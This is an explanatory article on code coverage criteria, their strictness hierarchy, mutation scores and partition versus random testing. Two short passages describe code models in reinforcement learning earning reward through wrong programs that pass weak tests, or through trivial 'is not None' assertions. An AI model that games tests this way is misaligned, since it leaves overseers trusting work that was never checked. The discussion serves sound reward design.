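# Code Coverage Criteria and Their Weak Link to Fault Detection

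## What coverage measures and what it leaves unmeasured

Code coverage measures how much of a program runs when its tests run. A tool records which parts of the code the tests reach and reports them as a percentage of the program's statements, branches or smaller units. Programmers use the report to find code that no test runs. Many companies also set the percentage as a target, which makes it a proxy for the share of the program's mistakes that the tests would catch.

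In ordinary work, nobody can directly measure the share of a program's faults that its tests detect. That would require a list of every fault in the program, and anyone who had the list would not need the tests. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) make this point in *Coverage and Its Discontents* and add that a coverage tool still gives a reading when every test passes. A programmer whose tests all pass cannot tell from that alone whether the program is sound or the tests are weak, and coverage is the easiest measure to get.

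### Tests, oracles and faults

A test case runs the program on some input and checks the output. A test suite is a collection of test cases, and its size is the number of cases in it. The oracle is whatever determines whether a result is right. In most suites it consists of assertions, lines in the test that compare an actual value with an expected one. Some oracles take no work to build, such as checking whether the program crashed. Others are very hard to build. Groce and colleagues observe that the easiest way to check that a file system works is to compare it with another file system that already does.

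A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is a wrong result that the mistake produces when the code runs. The program's state, meaning the values its variables hold at a given moment, comes between the two, and a fault can corrupt it without causing a visible failure. Writers on testing disagree about whether "error" means this corrupted state, as in Johnson's course slides, *Chapter 1 & 2 Highlights*, or a wrong output, as in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May.

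Test suites also help train code-writing models by reinforcement learning. A reward suite is the test suite whose results determine the model's reward, which is conventionally given only if the program passes every test, as *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) explains. Errors in the suite matter because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including a wrong program that passes every test (a false accept). *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports false-positive rates above 5% on four problems in a sample of 50 before further tests were added.

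### Statement, branch and condition coverage

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, 12 if the parcel weighs 10 kg or more, and nothing if the customer is a member. A programmer writes this:

```
def delivery_fee(weight, member):
    fee = 5
    if weight > 10:        # should be: weight >= 10
        fee = 12
    if member:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The comparison is wrong because a parcel of exactly 10 kg should cost 12. The suite has two test cases, and both pass. One uses a 12 kg parcel sent to a non-member, with an expected fee of 12. The other uses a 3 kg parcel sent to a member, with an expected fee of 0.

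Most coverage criteria are defined on the program's control-flow graph. Each node is a stretch of code that always runs from start to finish, and each edge is a possible jump from one node to the next. A run of the program follows a path through the graph. Roughly, statement coverage requires the tests to visit every node, and branch coverage requires them to follow every edge.

Statement coverage is the fraction of a program's executable statements that the test suite runs. The fee function has six, counting each "if" line as a statement. The 12 kg test skips only the line that sets the fee to 0, and the 3 kg test skips only the line that sets it to 12, so each covers 5/6. Together they cover 6/6, or 100%.

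More test cases do not always mean more coverage. In *Structural Testing* (2007), Pezzè and Young give the example of an 18-statement function that decodes text from web forms. Three test strings together miss one statement because none of the strings contains a malformed code, while one well-chosen string covers all 18.

Many tools count source lines instead of statements, so their coverage figures depend on how the programmer formats the code. The course text *Structural Testing* shows one test covering 6 of 10 lines of a method. When the method is rewritten with shorter "if" statements, the same test covers 5 of 6 lines, raising coverage from 60% to 83%.

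Branch coverage is the fraction of possible decision outcomes that the suite takes. The fee function has two decisions, each of which can be true or false, so there are four possible outcomes. The 12 kg test takes true and then false, and the 3 kg test takes false and then true, so the suite's branch coverage is 4/4. Branch coverage is stricter than statement coverage because an "if" with no "else" has no statement on its false side. A single test with a 12 kg parcel for a member would run all six statements but take only two of the four outcomes.

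A condition is an elementary true-or-false part of a decision, and condition coverage is the number of truth values that the conditions take during testing, divided by twice the number of conditions. In the fee function each decision holds a single condition, so condition coverage equals branch coverage. The two differ if the shop also charges 12 for fragile parcels and the decision becomes "weight is at least 10 or the parcel is fragile". Testing with one heavy parcel and one light one, neither of them fragile, takes both branches but never makes the fragility condition true, so condition coverage of that decision is only 3/4. Stricter criteria include MC/DC, which aviation regulators require for critical software, and the data-flow criteria, which track values from where the program sets them to where it uses them.

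Zhu and colleagues give one definition that covers all of these. An adequacy criterion is a function that takes a program, a specification and a test suite and returns a number between 0 and 1. Choosing a threshold, such as 0.8, turns the measurement into a rule for when to stop testing. A suite that meets all of a criterion's goals is adequate for it. Full coverage may be impossible, however, because a program can contain statements that no input will execute, and no algorithm can identify all such statements in every program. A score of 95% may therefore result from missing tests or from dead code, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

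### From running a fault to noticing it

Both tests of the fee function run the faulty comparison, but neither fails. A fault makes a test fail only if four things happen in sequence: reach, infect, propagate and reveal (abbreviated RIPR in the literature).

The test must first reach the fault. Every call to the fee function does so, since every call evaluates the weight comparison. Then the faulty code must corrupt the state. "Over 10" and "10 or more" give the same answer for every weight except exactly 10 kg, so a 12 kg or 3 kg parcel leaves the state correct. At 10 kg the fee stays at 5 when it should have become 12. That wrong value must then reach the output. For a member it doesn't, because the second decision overwrites it with 0, the right answer. Finally, an assertion must fail on the wrong value. A test that sends a 10 kg parcel to a non-member will fail if it expects 12, but will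 pass if it only asserts that the fee is not negative.

| Parcel and customer | Correct fee | Fee returned | Where the fault stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg, non-member | 12 | 12 | The state is never wrong |
| 3 kg, member | 0 | 0 | The state is never wrong |
| 10 kg, member | 0 | 0 | The wrong fee of 5 gives way to 0 |
| 10 kg, non-member | 12 | 5 | The output is wrong, and an exact assertion fails |

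Coverage records only the first of the four steps. All four rows reach the fault, so a coverage tool treats them alike. It would still report 100% if someone deleted every assertion from the suite because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the measurement does not depend on whether the outputs are correct.

In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) planted 43,577 small artificial faults in ten open-source Java projects and analysed more than 1.1 million test runs, each of which executed a planted fault. They compared the program's state in each run with its state in a fault-free run, once when the faulty method ended and again when the test ended. Depending on the project, 64.3% to 94.1% of the runs had a wrong state when the faulty method ended, and 84.9% to 92.6% of those still had a wrong state when the test ended.

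The last step varied most. In nine of the projects, 60.3% to 95.2% of the runs that ended with a wrong state failed, but in the tenth, a library called jline-reader, only about three in ten did. Across all four steps, the share of runs that executed a fault and then failed ranged from 22.0% in jline-reader to 67.2% in commons-text, a text-processing library. A whole suite detects more faults than these single-run figures suggest, because one test may catch a fault that another misses. Assertions don't account for every failure. In commons-cli, excluding faults that only alter a return value, about 30% of the failing runs left the faulty method abnormally, for instance through an uncaught exception.

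An example from Du and colleagues shows how easily a test can run faulty code without detecting the fault. The test charges a customer for one month's subscription, then asserts that the charge went through and that the wallet is empty. A planted fault cancels the membership during the same call. The test could check the membership status, but none of its assertions do, so it passes. Anyone rewarded for coverage can therefore earn the reward with tests that check very little. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which describes a method for training a model to write tests, gives coverage no weight in the reward for this reason. The model could otherwise earn reward by asserting that a result "is not None", which runs a line of code but checks almost nothing about what it computed.

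Test suites with exact assertions and equal coverage can still differ in the faults they find. Suppose the fee function's two tests sent a 12 kg parcel to a member and a 10 kg parcel to a non-member. The suite would still have two test cases and 100% statement and branch coverage, but one test would now fail. Zhu and colleagues recount two terms that Goodenough and Gerhart used in 1975 to describe this difference. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes every suite that satisfies it or fails every one. It is valid if, for every fault, at least one suite that satisfies it exposes that fault. Branch coverage is valid but unreliable for the mistake in the fee function, because some suites with full branch coverage catch the mistake and others do not. Howden concluded in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid in general, and researchers began looking for practical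 approximations.

### Code that is not there

The fault in the fee function is on a line of code, but many faults are not. Suppose the shop also has a rule against parcels over 30 kg, and the programmer forgot to implement it. The function then contains no statement about refusal and no decision about 30 kg, so the forgotten rule adds nothing to the denominator of any coverage fraction. These are faults of omission, and Pezzè and Young call the typical case a missing path fault.

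*Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) describes a function that can return a code for success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The program that calls it handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for the fatal error and for success reach 100% coverage. A third test, for the recoverable error, would expose the fault without raising coverage, so someone pruning the suite by coverage would discard it as redundant.

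Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Field Studies on Resilience*, classified 668 faults in twelve open-source programs, using the corrections developers made after release. In 429 of them (64.2%), the code lacked something it should have had. Another 221 (33.1%) had a wrong construct, and 18 (2.7%) had a superfluous one. The 64.2% should not be read as the share of faults that coverage misses, because the category includes missing assignments and missing halves of conditions as well as whole forgotten cases, and high coverage at least ensures that tests run the code near a small gap. The sample also consists of faults that had already escaped testing. The faults most like the forgotten 30 kg rule are missing checks, where an "if" or part of a condition was absent. There were 113 of these, about one in six of all the faults.

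### Mutants and mutation score

To find out whether coverage predicts how well a test suite detects faults, researchers need a separate measure of the suite's effectiveness, which is the share of faults it detects. It is hard to find enough faults to measure this, so researchers usually create them by making mutants. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed condition. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

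We can correct the comparison in the fee function to "10 or more" and then make five mutants of it. One changes the starting fee from 5 to 6, one changes "10 or more" back to "over 10", one charges 13 instead of 12, one swaps members and non-members, and one charges members 1 instead of 0. The original two tests kill the last three. The mutant with the changed comparison survives because neither test uses a 10 kg parcel, and the one with the changed starting fee survives because neither test ends with the standard fee. The suite has full statement and branch coverage, but its mutation score is 3/5, or 60%. Two more tests for non-members, one with a 10 kg parcel and one with a 3 kg parcel, would raise the score to 100%.

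Some mutants are equivalent to the original program, so no test can tell the two apart. For example, if the shop weighs parcels in whole kilograms, "over 9" means the same as "10 or more". Equivalent mutants should not count against the test suite, but finding them takes human inspection because no program can decide equivalence in general. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) puts their share at 10% to 40% of the mutants that tools generate, so any score that includes them has a wide margin of error.

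Researchers running large experiments use a shortcut to avoid this problem. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, treated every mutant that a project's full suite failed to kill as equivalent and excluded it. This removed 35% of the mutants in one project and 0.4% in another. They acknowledge that the shortcut overestimates the number of equivalent mutants. In the fee function example, if the two original tests were the full suite, both surviving mutants would be excluded and the score would rise from 3/5 to 3/3. The score therefore compares a smaller suite with the full one and excludes faults that the full suite misses.

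The argument for using mutants in place of real faults depends on two hypotheses, which *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) describes. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults are small deviations from it. The coupling effect is that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex faults. The fault in the fee function fits the first hypothesis well, but the forgotten 30 kg rule fits it badly. A tool that makes small changes to existing code cannot change a rule that was never written.

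In 2014, Groce and colleagues found the evidence for both hypotheses interesting but less than compelling. They also noted that most mutation tools put at least one mutant on nearly every statement. A test has to run a statement to kill a mutant there, so coverage and mutation score tend to rise together because of where the mutants are placed. Nobody has shown that real faults are spread this evenly, so an experiment in which coverage closely tracks mutation score may overstate how well coverage tracks the faults programmers actually make.

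## How the criteria are ordered by strictness

Testing theorists compare the strictness of criteria with a relation called subsumption. Criterion A subsumes criterion B if, for every program and specification, every suite adequate for A is also adequate for B. One suite adequate for A but not for B is enough to show that A does not subsume B. Two criteria are incomparable if neither subsumes the other.

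Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, because a suite that follows every edge of the control-flow graph also visits every node. The reverse is not true, as the single test with a 12 kg parcel for a member showed.

### From single conditions to all their combinations

Condition coverage does not subsume branch coverage, although it sounds stricter. Suppose the decision is "a and b", and one test makes a true and b false while another makes a false and b true. Each condition takes both values, but the decision is false both times, so the code on the true branch never runs. (In many languages the program skips b when a is false. If the coverage tool counts only the conditions that the program evaluated, some test must make both a and b true, and this counterexample no longer works.) Branch coverage does not subsume condition coverage either, as the rule about fragile parcels showed, so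 the two are incomparable.

Condition/decision coverage requires both condition coverage and decision coverage, so it subsumes both. It is still easy to satisfy. For "a and b", two tests are enough, one with both conditions true and one with both false. "a or b" gives the same results on these tests, so they would not detect a programmer's mistake of writing "or" instead of "and".

MC/DC closes this gap. For each condition it requires a pair of tests that differ in that condition alone and give the decision different outcomes. Consider "a and (b or c)", and write TTF for a test with a true, b true and c false. To show the effect of a, "b or c" must be true in both tests, and TTF and FTF meet that requirement. To show the effect of b, a must be true and c false, which gives TTF and TFF. To show the effect of c, a must be true and b false, which gives TFT and TFF. Two of the tests serve in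 more than one pair, so four are enough:

| Test | Outcome of the decision | Pairs it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | a (with FTF), b (with TFF) |
| FTF | False | a (with TTF) |
| TFF | False | b (with TTF), c (with TFT) |
| TFT | True | c (with TFF) |

Every MC/DC pair contains both values of its condition and both outcomes of the decision, so MC/DC subsumes condition/decision coverage. Multiple-condition coverage is stricter still, because it requires every combination of values. This decision needs eight tests, and each further condition doubles the number. For ten conditions joined by "and", multiple-condition coverage takes 1,024 tests, while MC/DC takes 11, one with every condition true and ten that each make a different condition false.

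Sometimes a condition cannot change alone. In "(member and weight < 10) or (not member and weight < 5)", membership appears twice, and no test can change one occurrence without the other. Versions of MC/DC differ in how strictly they require the other conditions to stay fixed. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)* (2001), a report from the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines three of them.

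*Subsumption of Condition Coverage Techniques by Mutation Testing* (Offutt and Voas, 1996) places mutation testing above the condition criteria in the same ordering. For branch coverage, consider two mutants that replace a decision with the constants "true" and "false". Only a test that makes the original decision false can kill the first, and only a test that makes it true can kill the second, so a suite that kills both has taken both branches. This argument holds only if the mutation tool creates such mutants.

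### Paths and the flow of values

Path coverage requires the tests to follow every path from a program's entry to its exit, so it subsumes branch coverage. The fee function has four paths, since a parcel can be heavy or light and the customer can be a member or not. The original two tests follow only two. Path coverage does not subsume condition coverage, because a path shows the outcome of each decision but not which of its conditions were true.

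*Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information* (Rapps and Weyuker, 1985) describes two problems with path coverage. A program with a loop may have infinitely many paths, and a program may be right for one input and wrong for another that follows the same path. For example, suppose the shop tests 12 kg and 3 kg parcels, each for a member and a non-member. These four tests cover all four paths of the fee function and pass, but a 10 kg parcel still gets the wrong fee.

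Rapps and Weyuker proposed the data-flow criteria to fill the gap between branch coverage and path coverage. They argued that there is no reason to believe a computation is right if no test ever uses its result. A definition gives a variable a value. A c-use computes with that value or outputs it, and a p-use helps determine which branch the program takes. A test covers a definition and a use if it runs from the definition to the use without assigning the variable again in between. For a p-use, the tests must do this for both branches of the decision.

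Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, later added all-c-uses to the family. The main criteria are these:

- All-defs requires every definition to reach at least one use.
- All-c-uses requires every definition to reach each of its c-uses.
- All-p-uses requires every definition to reach each of its p-uses, on both branches.
- All-uses requires everything that all-c-uses and all-p-uses require.
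- All-du-paths requires every route from a definition to each of its uses, apart from routes that go round a loop on the way.

In the fee function, the variable `fee` has three definitions, which set it to 5, 12 and 0, and one use, on the return line. The 12 kg test for a non-member returns 12, and the 3 kg test for a member returns 0. No test returns 5, because the only light parcel belongs to a member and the 0 replaces the 5. The suite has full branch coverage and satisfies all-p-uses, but it fails all-defs.

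Adding a third test, with a 3 kg parcel for a non-member, satisfies all-defs, all-c-uses and all-uses. This test also kills the mutant that changes the starting fee from 5 to 6, which the original suite missed. It does not expose the faulty comparison, since 5 is the right fee for 3 kg. All-du-paths needs a fourth test because the value of `member` can reach the second decision either through the line that sets the fee to 12 or around it, and the tests must follow both routes into both branches, which means covering all four paths.

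Rapps and Weyuker found that all-defs and branch coverage were incomparable, though they had expected all-defs to be stricter. Suppose the fee function also printed a fixed warning for parcels over 30 kg. The warning neither defines nor uses a variable, and the first decision already uses the weight, so tests can satisfy all-defs without a parcel over 30 kg. This finding led Rapps and Weyuker to separate p-uses from c-uses. All-p-uses does subsume branch coverage, because it requires tests to take both branches of every decision that depends on a variable.

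They illustrated the value of combining the two kinds of use with a program that approximates square roots in a loop. Two of its lines are in the wrong order, so one branch of the loop stores a wrong number, which causes a problem only if the loop repeats and reads it. A suite can satisfy branch coverage, and even all-p-uses, without testing that case. All-defs requires a test of that case but not of the branch that rejects bad input, while all-uses requires tests of both.

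The table lists the main steps of the hierarchy and the minimum number of tests each criterion requires for the fee function. Each decision in that function has a single condition, so the condition-based criteria all require the same two tests.

| Criterion | Subsumes directly | Fewest tests for the fee function |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | None of these | 1 |
| Condition | None of these | 2 |
| Branch | Statement | 2 |
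| Condition/decision | Branch, condition | 2 |
| MC/DC | Condition/decision | 2 |
| Multiple-condition | MC/DC | 2 |
| All-defs | None of these | 3 |
| All-c-uses | None of these | 3 |
| All-p-uses | Branch | 2 |
| All-uses | All-defs, all-c-uses, all-p-uses | 3 |
| All-du-paths | All-uses | 4 |
| Path | All-du-paths | 4 |

Few of these criteria are used outside research. In 2014, Groce and colleagues judged that only statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC had significant use in real development. Inozemtseva and Holmes left data-flow coverage out of their experiment that year because very few Java tools could measure it.

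### Goals that no test can meet

The hierarchy in the table assumes that every goal can be met by some test, which is often false. Frankl and Weyuker give the example of a loop that always runs exactly five times. The control-flow graph also contains paths that go round the loop four or six times, but no input makes the program follow them, so even a suite containing every possible input would fall short of path coverage.

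Data-flow criteria can also require infeasible paths. Zhu and colleagues report that Weyuker measured two groups of programs and found that, on average, 49% and 56% of the paths that all-du-paths requires were infeasible. A suite that covered about half of the required paths might therefore have covered all the feasible ones.

Frankl and Weyuker therefore redefined each criterion to count only the goals that some input can meet. Every program then has an adequate suite. Under the original definitions, some programs had none, and no algorithm could decide for every program whether one existed. However, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given suite is adequate under the new definitions.

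The new definitions also break part of the hierarchy. One example is a program that reads x and y, prints "hello" exactly twice in a loop, and then prints x only if y is not negative. Every run goes round the loop before it uses x or y. All-du-paths leaves out paths that go round a loop, and the only path left skips the loop, which no input can do. The feasible version of all-du-paths drops this requirement without replacing it. A single test with a negative y then satisfies the feasible version without running the line that prints x. So feasible all-du-paths no longer subsumes all-uses, branch coverage or even statement coverage.

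All-p-uses stops subsuming branch coverage for a different reason, which is that a decision may read a variable that no feasible path assigns first. Suppose the only line that assigns the variable is one that no input reaches. The feasible version of all-p-uses then requires nothing at that decision, so a suite may skip one of the branches. Frankl and Weyuker proved that all-p-uses subsumes branch coverage again if, for every feasible branch that depends on a variable, some feasible path assigns the variable first. No algorithm can check this condition for every program. They suggest looking for variables that the program may read before assigning them, and checking branch coverage separately if there are any.

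Maldonado, Chaim and Jino (1992), in *Bridging the gap*, restored the hierarchy with a different family of criteria. These criteria pair a variable's definition with places where the program could use that value, whether or not it does. They stay ordered by strictness between branch coverage and path coverage even when some paths are infeasible.

### Why a stricter criterion can be less likely to find a fault

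Subsumption compares what criteria require of tests, and its definition does not involve faults. In 1989, the testing theorist Richard Hamlet questioned whether subsumption was related to fault detection. Frankl and Weyuker (1993) proved in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* that one criterion can subsume another and still be less likely to detect a fault.

The proof needs a model of how testers choose their tests. Each goal of a criterion has a subdomain, which is the set of inputs that meet the goal. Subdomains may overlap, and two goals may have the same one. The tester picks one input at random from each subdomain, with every input in it equally likely and every pick independent of the others. If subdomain i contains dᵢ inputs, of which mᵢ make the program fail, the probability that at least one of the k tests fails is

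P = 1 − (1 − m₁/d₁) × (1 − m₂/d₂) × … × (1 − mₖ/dₖ)

An example with another delivery rule shows how the stricter criterion can lose. Members who spend at least 50 get free delivery, non-members who spend less than 50 pay 7, and everyone else pays 5. The programmer forgets the charge of 7 and writes a single decision, "member and spend at least 50", which gives a fee of 0 if true and 5 if false. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs:

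| Member | Spends at least 50 | Inputs | Inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| No | No | 40 | 40 |

Branch coverage has two subdomains, the 20 inputs that make the decision true and the 80 that make it false. Its probability of detecting the fault is 1 − (1 − 0/20) × (1 − 40/80), or 50%. MC/DC for a decision of the form "a and b" requires three combinations: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. No input in these combinations fails, so MC/DC has a 0% probability of detecting the fault in this model, even though it subsumes branch coverage and uses three tests instead of two.

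MC/DC does worse here because it restricts tests of the false branch to two of the three groups of inputs, and the fault is in the third. If instead only the 20 non-members who spend at least 50 got a wrong fee, MC/DC would be certain to detect the fault, and branch coverage would have a 25% chance. Knowing that MC/DC subsumes branch coverage is therefore not enough to predict which will do better on an unknown fault.

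### Relations that do carry a guarantee

Frankl and Weyuker looked for stronger relations between criteria, one of which is "covers". Criterion A covers criterion B if every subdomain of B is the union of some of A's subdomains. In the delivery example, MC/DC does not cover branch coverage, because the 40 failing inputs belong to the false branch but to none of MC/DC's subdomains. Multiple-condition coverage does cover branch coverage, because it has a subdomain for each row of the table, and the last three rows together make up the false branch. One of its four tests must come from the 40 failing inputs, so it always finds the fault.

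Even when A covers B, A can be less likely to detect a fault, because the same subdomain of A may be used in two different unions. Suppose a program takes whole numbers from 1 to 11 and fails on five of the numbers from 2 to 10. Criterion B has two subdomains, 1 to 10 and 2 to 11. Criterion A has three: the number 1, the numbers 2 to 10, and the number 11. A covers B, since adding 1 or 11 to the subdomain 2 to 10 gives each of B's subdomains. B takes two tests, each with a 5 in 10 chance of failing, so it detects the fault with probability 1 − (1/2)², or 75%. A takes only one test from 2 to 10, so it detects the fault with probability 5/9, or about 56%.

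The "properly covers" relation rules out this double counting. A properly covers B if you can build all of B's subdomains from A's without using any subdomain more often than it appears in A's list. If A's list had the subdomain from 2 to 10 twice, A would properly cover B. A's probability of detecting a fault would then be 1 − (4/9)², or about 80%, compared with 75% for B.

In *Provable improvements on branch testing*, Frankl and Weyuker (1993) compare criteria using a theorem that provides this guarantee. If A properly covers B, then a suite with one random test from each of A's subdomains is at least as likely to detect a fault as a suite chosen in the same way for B. The reason is easiest to see when the pieces, the subdomains of A that make up a subdomain of B, do not overlap. The failure rate of B's subdomain is then the average of its pieces' failure rates, weighted by size, so a random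 test from at least one piece is at least as likely to fail as a random test from the whole subdomain. Because no piece is used twice, the argument applies to each of B's subdomains separately.

This guarantee allows the two test suites to differ in size. In the example with the duplicated group, A takes four tests and B takes two, so a stricter criterion's advantage may come from the extra tests. The theorem also assumes that every input in a subdomain is equally likely to be chosen, so it does not apply directly to a programmer who picks convenient inputs.

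Subsumption does guarantee that a stricter criterion gives at least as high a chance of detecting a fault when the tester generates tests without regard to the criterion and uses it only to decide when to stop. This is because the stricter criterion can never stop the tester earlier. Zhu and colleagues recount the proof, which Zhu published in 1996.

In the delivery example, suppose the tester draws inputs at random, with replacement, from all 100. If the tester stops on reaching full branch coverage, there is a 77% chance that the tests include at least one of the 40 failing inputs. Stopping at full MC/DC instead raises that chance to 90%, but also raises the average number of tests from 5.25 to about 9.2.

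## Whether dividing the input space beats random testing

Frankl and Weyuker's model for comparing criteria also allows a comparison with random testing, which draws every input from the whole input space and ignores the code. Testing theorists use the term partition testing for any method that takes a test from each of several subdomains, as a coverage criterion does with one subdomain for each goal. A strict partition puts every input in exactly one subdomain. Path coverage does this, but branch coverage doesn't, because one input usually takes several branches. Most of the theory concerns strict partitions.

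Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a subdomain homogeneous if the program fails on all of its inputs or on none of them. If every subdomain were homogeneous, one test from each would expose every failure. They point out that a tester can usually draw such subdomains only after finding the faults, which they compare to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it. Real subdomains mix inputs that cause failures with inputs that don't, so a test from a subdomain that contains failures can still miss the fault.

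### A program with 100 inputs

Suppose a program has d possible inputs and fails on m of them, so its failure rate is θ = m/d. A random tester draws n inputs, with every input equally likely each time and repeats allowed. The probability that at least one of them fails is

P = 1 − (1 − θ)^n

Now divide the inputs into k subdomains that do not overlap, and write θᵢ for the failure rate of subdomain i, which was mᵢ/dᵢ in Frankl and Weyuker's formula. That formula took one test from each subdomain. With nᵢ tests from subdomain i, it becomes

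P = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

For a fair comparison, the numbers n₁ to nₖ must add up to n. Both formulas assume an oracle that recognises every failure.

Take a program with 100 inputs, 8 of which fail, and a tester who can afford two tests. Partition testing takes one test from each of two subdomains:

| Division of the 100 inputs | Failure rates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
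| None (random testing) | 8/100 | 15.4% |
| Two halves, with 4 failing inputs in each | 4/50 and 4/50 | 15.4% |
| Two halves, with all 8 failing inputs in one | 8/50 and 0/50 | 16.0% |
| One correct input, and the other 99 | 0/1 and 8/99 | 8.1% |
| The 8 failing inputs, and the other 92 | 8/8 and 0/92 | 100% |

Dividing the inputs into halves barely changes the chance of detection, even when all the failures are in one half. The split into 1 and 99 nearly halves that chance, because it uses one of the two tests on an input that works. The last division guarantees detection, but drawing it requires knowing which inputs fail.

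### The simulations of 1984 and 1990

In the late 1970s, two books on testing gave opposite advice about random testing. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" method of designing tests, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for the final testing of a program. The disagreement led Duran and Ntafos to compare random and partition testing by simulation in 1984.

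They simulated programs with 25 or 50 subdomains of varying size and took one test from each. A subdomain had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. The two methods performed almost equally well, although partition testing should have had an advantage because nearly every subdomain was close to homogeneous. In the simulations, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be more efficient if seven extra tests took less effort than working out the subdomains.

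Hamlet and Taylor found this result so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations with other settings. In one run of the original case, partition testing detected a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. They varied the number of subdomains, the number of tests in each and the failure rates, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Making the subdomains more homogeneous helped partition testing only slightly.

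The location of the failures mattered more. When Hamlet and Taylor made the subdomains with high failure rates smaller, so that random inputs reached them less often, the relative effectiveness of random testing fell to as little as 77%. In another experiment, they kept the program's overall failure rate low and constant, and used one exposed subdomain and 24 "hidden" ones, which random inputs seldom reach. Partition testing was clearly better when each hidden subdomain had at least a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs, but random testing was significantly better when that chance was 0.1%.

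They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage "only from increased sampling in regions where failures can occur". This was a criticism of coverage, because most coverage methods are designed to make subdomains homogeneous and don't account for how likely each one is to contain failures. They proposed an alternative they named suspicion testing, which puts extra tests on the routines most likely to be wrong, such as those with a history of failure or written by the least experienced programmer.

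Hamlet and Taylor also asked how much confidence a passing suite deserves. To be 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester must run about 4.6 million random tests drawn from typical use and see them all pass. One passing test in each of 100 subdomains gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, and choosing the subdomains cleverly does not lower that bound to one in a million.

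One weakness of these simulations, which Hamlet and Taylor acknowledge, is that the average failure rate in the original setting was about 4%, far higher than a released program should have. The results also depend on the failure distributions that the experimenters chose.

### Proportional sampling

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) compared the two methods analytically instead. It proved that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to detect a failure if all subdomains have the same size and receive the same number of tests. The two table rows with halves are examples. A tester who plans several tests in one subdomain can therefore split it into that many equal parts and take one test from each without lowering the chance of detecting a failure. Chen and colleagues note that most of Weyuker and Jeng's other conditions have little practical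 use because they depend on failure rates that nobody knows before testing.

Few practical divisions produce subdomains of equal size. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, generalised the result to subdomains of unequal size. Under proportional sampling, each subdomain receives tests in proportion to its size, so the ratio of tests to inputs, nᵢ/dᵢ, is the same in every subdomain. Partition testing is then never worse than random testing, wherever the failing inputs are.

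Under proportional sampling, partition testing is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure, because a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same values with the same weights. A single random test finds no failure with probability equal to the arithmetic mean of the subdomains' values of 1 − θᵢ, weighted by size. For partition testing, the corresponding probability per test is the geometric mean of those values, weighted the same way.

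Suppose the tester of the 100-input program can afford five tests and divides the inputs into subdomains of 20 and 80. Random testing detects a failure with probability 34.1%. Proportional sampling takes one test from the small subdomain and four from the large one:

| Tests from the 20 | Tests from the 80 | Chance if all 8 failures are in the 20 | Chance if all 8 failures are in the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
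| 1 | 4 | 40.0% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.0% | 10.0% |

The disproportionate allocation in the second row favors the small subdomain, which works well if the tester is right that failures are concentrated there and badly if not. In 2000, Chen and Yu proved that proportional sampling is the only allocation that is at least as good as random testing for every program.

Ntafos, who co-wrote the 1984 simulation study, criticised proportional sampling in 1998. Keeping the proportions exact can require a very large number of tests. The split into 1 and 99 inputs, for example, needs 100. He also argued that proportional sampling makes partition testing behave like random testing, and he found little difference between the two in simulations. In those simulations, going from 100 tests to 4,000 raised the chance of detection only from 93% to 99.95%.

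Chen and colleagues replied that they had never advised testers to add tests until the proportions were exact. A tester can approximate them by taking one test from each subdomain and then giving each further test to the subdomain with the lowest ratio of tests to inputs. They added that two probabilities already close to 1 cannot differ by much. They also said they had claimed only that the strategy was safe when the tester knows nothing about where the failures are, not that it was the best one.

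The reply is a better answer to the objection about feasibility than to the one about the size of the gain. In an experiment on published programs with seeded errors, a version of proportional sampling with equal subdomains and one test in each improved on random testing by 7.5% on average, with results ranging from a statistically insignificant improvement to 27%. *PSALM* (2025) extends the method to metamorphic testing, which checks relations between the outputs for related inputs instead of comparing each output with a known correct answer.

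### Uncertain failure rates

Proportional sampling protects the tester against the worst placement of the failing inputs. In 1999, Gutjahr treated the uncertain failure rates as random variables and studied how partition testing performs on average. According to Chen and colleagues, his main result is that if the failure rates of the k subdomains are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to detect a fault.

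A gain of this size requires subdomains that are very unequal in size and nearly homogeneous. Suppose there are ten subdomains, one of which contains almost all the inputs. Each subdomain has an independent 1% chance of failing on all its inputs, and otherwise works on all of them. Ten random tests will almost certainly all come from the large subdomain, so they have about a 1% chance of detecting a failure. Running one test from each subdomain raises that chance to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

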